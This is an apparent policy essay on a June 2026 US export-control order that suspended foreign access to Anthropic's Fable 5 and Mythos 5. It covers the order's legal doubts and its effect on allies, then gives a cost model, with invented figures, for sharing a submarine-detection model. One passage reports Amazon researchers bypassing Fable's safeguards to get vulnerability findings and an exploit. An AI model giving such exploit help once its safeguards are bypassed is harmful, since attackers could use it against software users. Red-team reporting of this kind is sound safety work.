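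On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The letter barred Anthropic from giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence, under threat of civil and criminal penalties, as NewsTimes (2026) reported from Bloomberg's copy. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

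According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The letter did not explain how. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that weaker models could do everything in the report, but the company relied on its own tests and badly wanted the ban lifted. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

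Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to do this. Handing over weights is probably an export because the recipient gets the technology itself, whereas a person who prompts a hosted model receives only an answer. Mayer Brown pointed to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. It also pointed to a bill in Congress that would give Commerce authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had it. The best argument on the other side is that someone with enough answers can train an imitation of the model. But Harvard Law Review noted that American rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June.

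If the US Commerce Department's interpretation stands, suppliers will no longer avoid export controls by hosting a civilian model in their own country. This could matter more than the old rule on weights to a defence ministry that has built tools on an American company's model.

### Eighteen days in June

Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations and their foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Commerce can withdraw access again whenever it chooses, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

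Allied governments waited longer for Mythos. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, in late May, but told it in June that this was no longer possible. Techzine reported that some participants kept an earlier version, Mythos Preview, throughout the ban, but did not establish how Anthropic had chosen them. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, ten weeks after the controls ended, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). A newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed by then, but ENISA did not get it. An unnamed source in the same article said that Britain's institute did not get it either, although the institute had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original.

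The US government caused only part of the delay. Anthropic and the EU had been arguing over the terms of ENISA's access since May, and the order complicated talks that were already slow.

### What restriction buys

Refusing a partner the model lowers the risk of theft and is easier to correct than giving it to the wrong partner. Commerce restored Fable in under three weeks, but a supplier cannot recall weights it has delivered. A cautious supplier can begin with hosted access and deliver the weights once the partner has passed inspections for a year.

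Withholding access can also persuade a partner to improve its security. After the Pentagon hinted that it might slow its sharing of data with Japan, Japan greatly increased its cyber spending. A supplier that has already shared its best model has less left to offer in exchange for such improvements.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that restrictions on valuable technology will not fully prevent its spread. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* likewise cited reports that Chinese models already did most of what Fable could. This is a good objection to restricting access to a general-purpose model. It is much weaker for a model trained on secret recordings of submarines, because nobody sells a substitute and a rival cannot easily make one.

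### What excluded allies lose, and what they do next

The June order affected cyber defenders first. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift it, according to the German Marshall Fund. The allies lost tools that find flaws in their own software, so the order may have made some weak networks weaker. A project that relies on the defences of every partner holding the model has a particular reason to avoid that. Chatham House added that cutting off foreign safety institutes reduces the evidence about what the models can do.

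If a submarine-hunting project withheld its model from one navy, that navy's aircraft might label a contact a trawler when an ally's model classified it as a submarine, and the crews would have no common system to check. The excluded navy would also have less reason to send its recordings to an ally, so the shared model would slowly become worse in the waters that navy patrols.

A partner that is refused the model might train its own. Suppose a partner with a 20% annual risk of theft builds a model from its own recordings, and that model has half the blind spots of the shared one. The supplier's weights are still safe, but an enemy who steals the partner's model can practise exploiting many of the same weaknesses, and the supplier has no right to inspect the machines that hold it. Any estimate of how often this would happen is a guess. The evidence that allies want alternatives is stronger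 than the evidence that they protect them badly. France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it was replacing the American company Palantir with a French supplier, ChapsVision, and Germany's equivalent has also changed vendors, according to the German Marshall Fund.

Hosted access would not have protected anyone from the June order, because the order restricted access itself. It made Fable unavailable for about 19 days. A service that works 99% of the time is down for under four days a year, so this one government decision caused about as much downtime as five years of ordinary faults. A navy with its own copy of a model could still have lost updates and technical help, as with the F-35, but its aircraft would have kept flying with the last version.

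The governments have responded to this dependence differently:

- The **United States** treats access as something that it grants and may take back. A White House official nevertheless said that companies take part voluntarily and that the government does not approve releases, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The June letters are hard to square with that. An executive order of 2 June also gives American agencies an early look at powerful models before any other trusted partner, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* pointed out.
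- The **European Union** wants access without giving up its own rules. A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in July that the bloc was looking forward to further talks with Anthropic but that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", Axios reported. Meanwhile it was using a cyber model from OpenAI.
- **Britain** has mostly chosen closeness. It shares the F-35 laboratory and the AUKUS exemption, and the Ministry of Defence told Parliament that it benefits from its partners' use of the P-8 software until British aircraft carry it.
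- **Australia** has gone further in law than Britain, with criminal offences that protect the shared technology. But its air force also planned its own protection for F-35 data, so closeness has not meant complete trust.

In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that European allies were demanding access to American models while building their own defence AI. These two aims are compatible. In its June article, Chatham House described a choice for middle powers between aligning with a superpower and coordinating with one another, and warned that alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The order that led to the EU losing its offer of Mythos came nine days after the article appeared.

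Allies could accept American control more easily if they knew the rules beforehand. A United Arab Emirates official asked for trusted partners to help set the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". G7 leaders discussed a scheme for trusted partners in June, and the German Marshall Fund proposed a transatlantic working group to settle disputes before they interrupt service. For a defence project, the equivalent is a clause in the agreement that lists the grounds for cutting a partner off, requires notice except during an active breach, and names who hears the appeal. No clause can physically stop a supplier that controls access from cutting it off, so a partner that would be in danger without the model should also have a sealed reserve copy or a simpler model of its own.

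### A weak partner with the best recordings

Suppose a small coastal state belongs to the five-member project and has a 20% annual risk of an intrusion. Only its sensors cover a shallow strait that an enemy's submarines use to reach the open sea, and without its recordings the shared model will do badly there. The project then has very strong security reasons to keep this partner out and very strong military reasons to bring it in.

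In this example, which uses invented figures, the partner's recordings would be worth $60 million a year to the group, and a theft of the model would still cost $500 million. Under hosted access, an intruder at this partner has a one-in-four chance of either reaching another partner's copy or building a useful imitation of the model by querying it. Security assistance costs $5 million a year and halves the partner's risk.

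| Arrangement | Annual chance of losing the model | Expected loss from theft | Value of recordings, less assistance | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 8% | $39 million | $0 | −$39 million |
| Hosted access | 12% | $62 million | $60 million | −$2 million |
| Joint training, with a copy | 26% | $131 million | $60 million | −$71 million |
| Assistance, then a copy | 17% | $85 million | $55 million | −$30 million |
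| Assistance and hosted access | 10% | $50 million | $55 million | +$5 million |

**Exclusion** protects the model better than any other arrangement here, but it does not protect the recordings, which stay on the weak partner's network. Anyone who steals them can learn what the strait's sensors pick up. Exclusion is the right choice only if the recordings add little. With these figures, hosted access is better once they are worth more than $23 million a year.

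Joint training by federated learning keeps the partner's recordings at home but puts the model weights on the same poorly defended network, so it is better than excluding the partner only if the recordings are worth at least $92 million a year. It also makes poisoning harder to detect, and because only one partner covers the strait, the others would have no similar contribution to compare with that partner's.

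Security assistance alone is slow. Japan's allies warned it about its security in 2020 and were still unhappy with its progress a year later, and a small state may have fewer specialists to hire. If the project waits for good security before accepting any recordings, it could lose years of data. Hosted access can start sooner, on a few separate machines that the partners can inspect, while the assistance money is spent on securing the rest of the network. The assistance must also cover the sensors and recording stations, because false recordings could enter the model there however well the host protects the weights.

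The combined arrangement depends on the coastal state agreeing to send its recordings abroad in return for a service that somebody else can switch off. After June 2026, it could reasonably hesitate. It has a strong bargaining position because the others need its strait, and it could ask for the right to stop supplying recordings if it loses access to the service. It could also ask the host to delete the recordings it has already sent, though that would not remove what the model had learned from them.

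The partner's crews would still need something to use when an enemy jams the link. The project could give them a smaller model trained only on recordings from the strait and on public data. An enemy who stole it would learn a good deal about detection in those waters, though they could learn much of that from the recordings on the same network anyway. They would learn far less about what the allies can hear elsewhere. If the partner's defences pass inspection later, the others can reconsider giving it the full weights. At a 2% risk, the partner's copy would add $9 million a year in expected losses, and by then the partners would know from experience how much better the model works with the strait's recordings.
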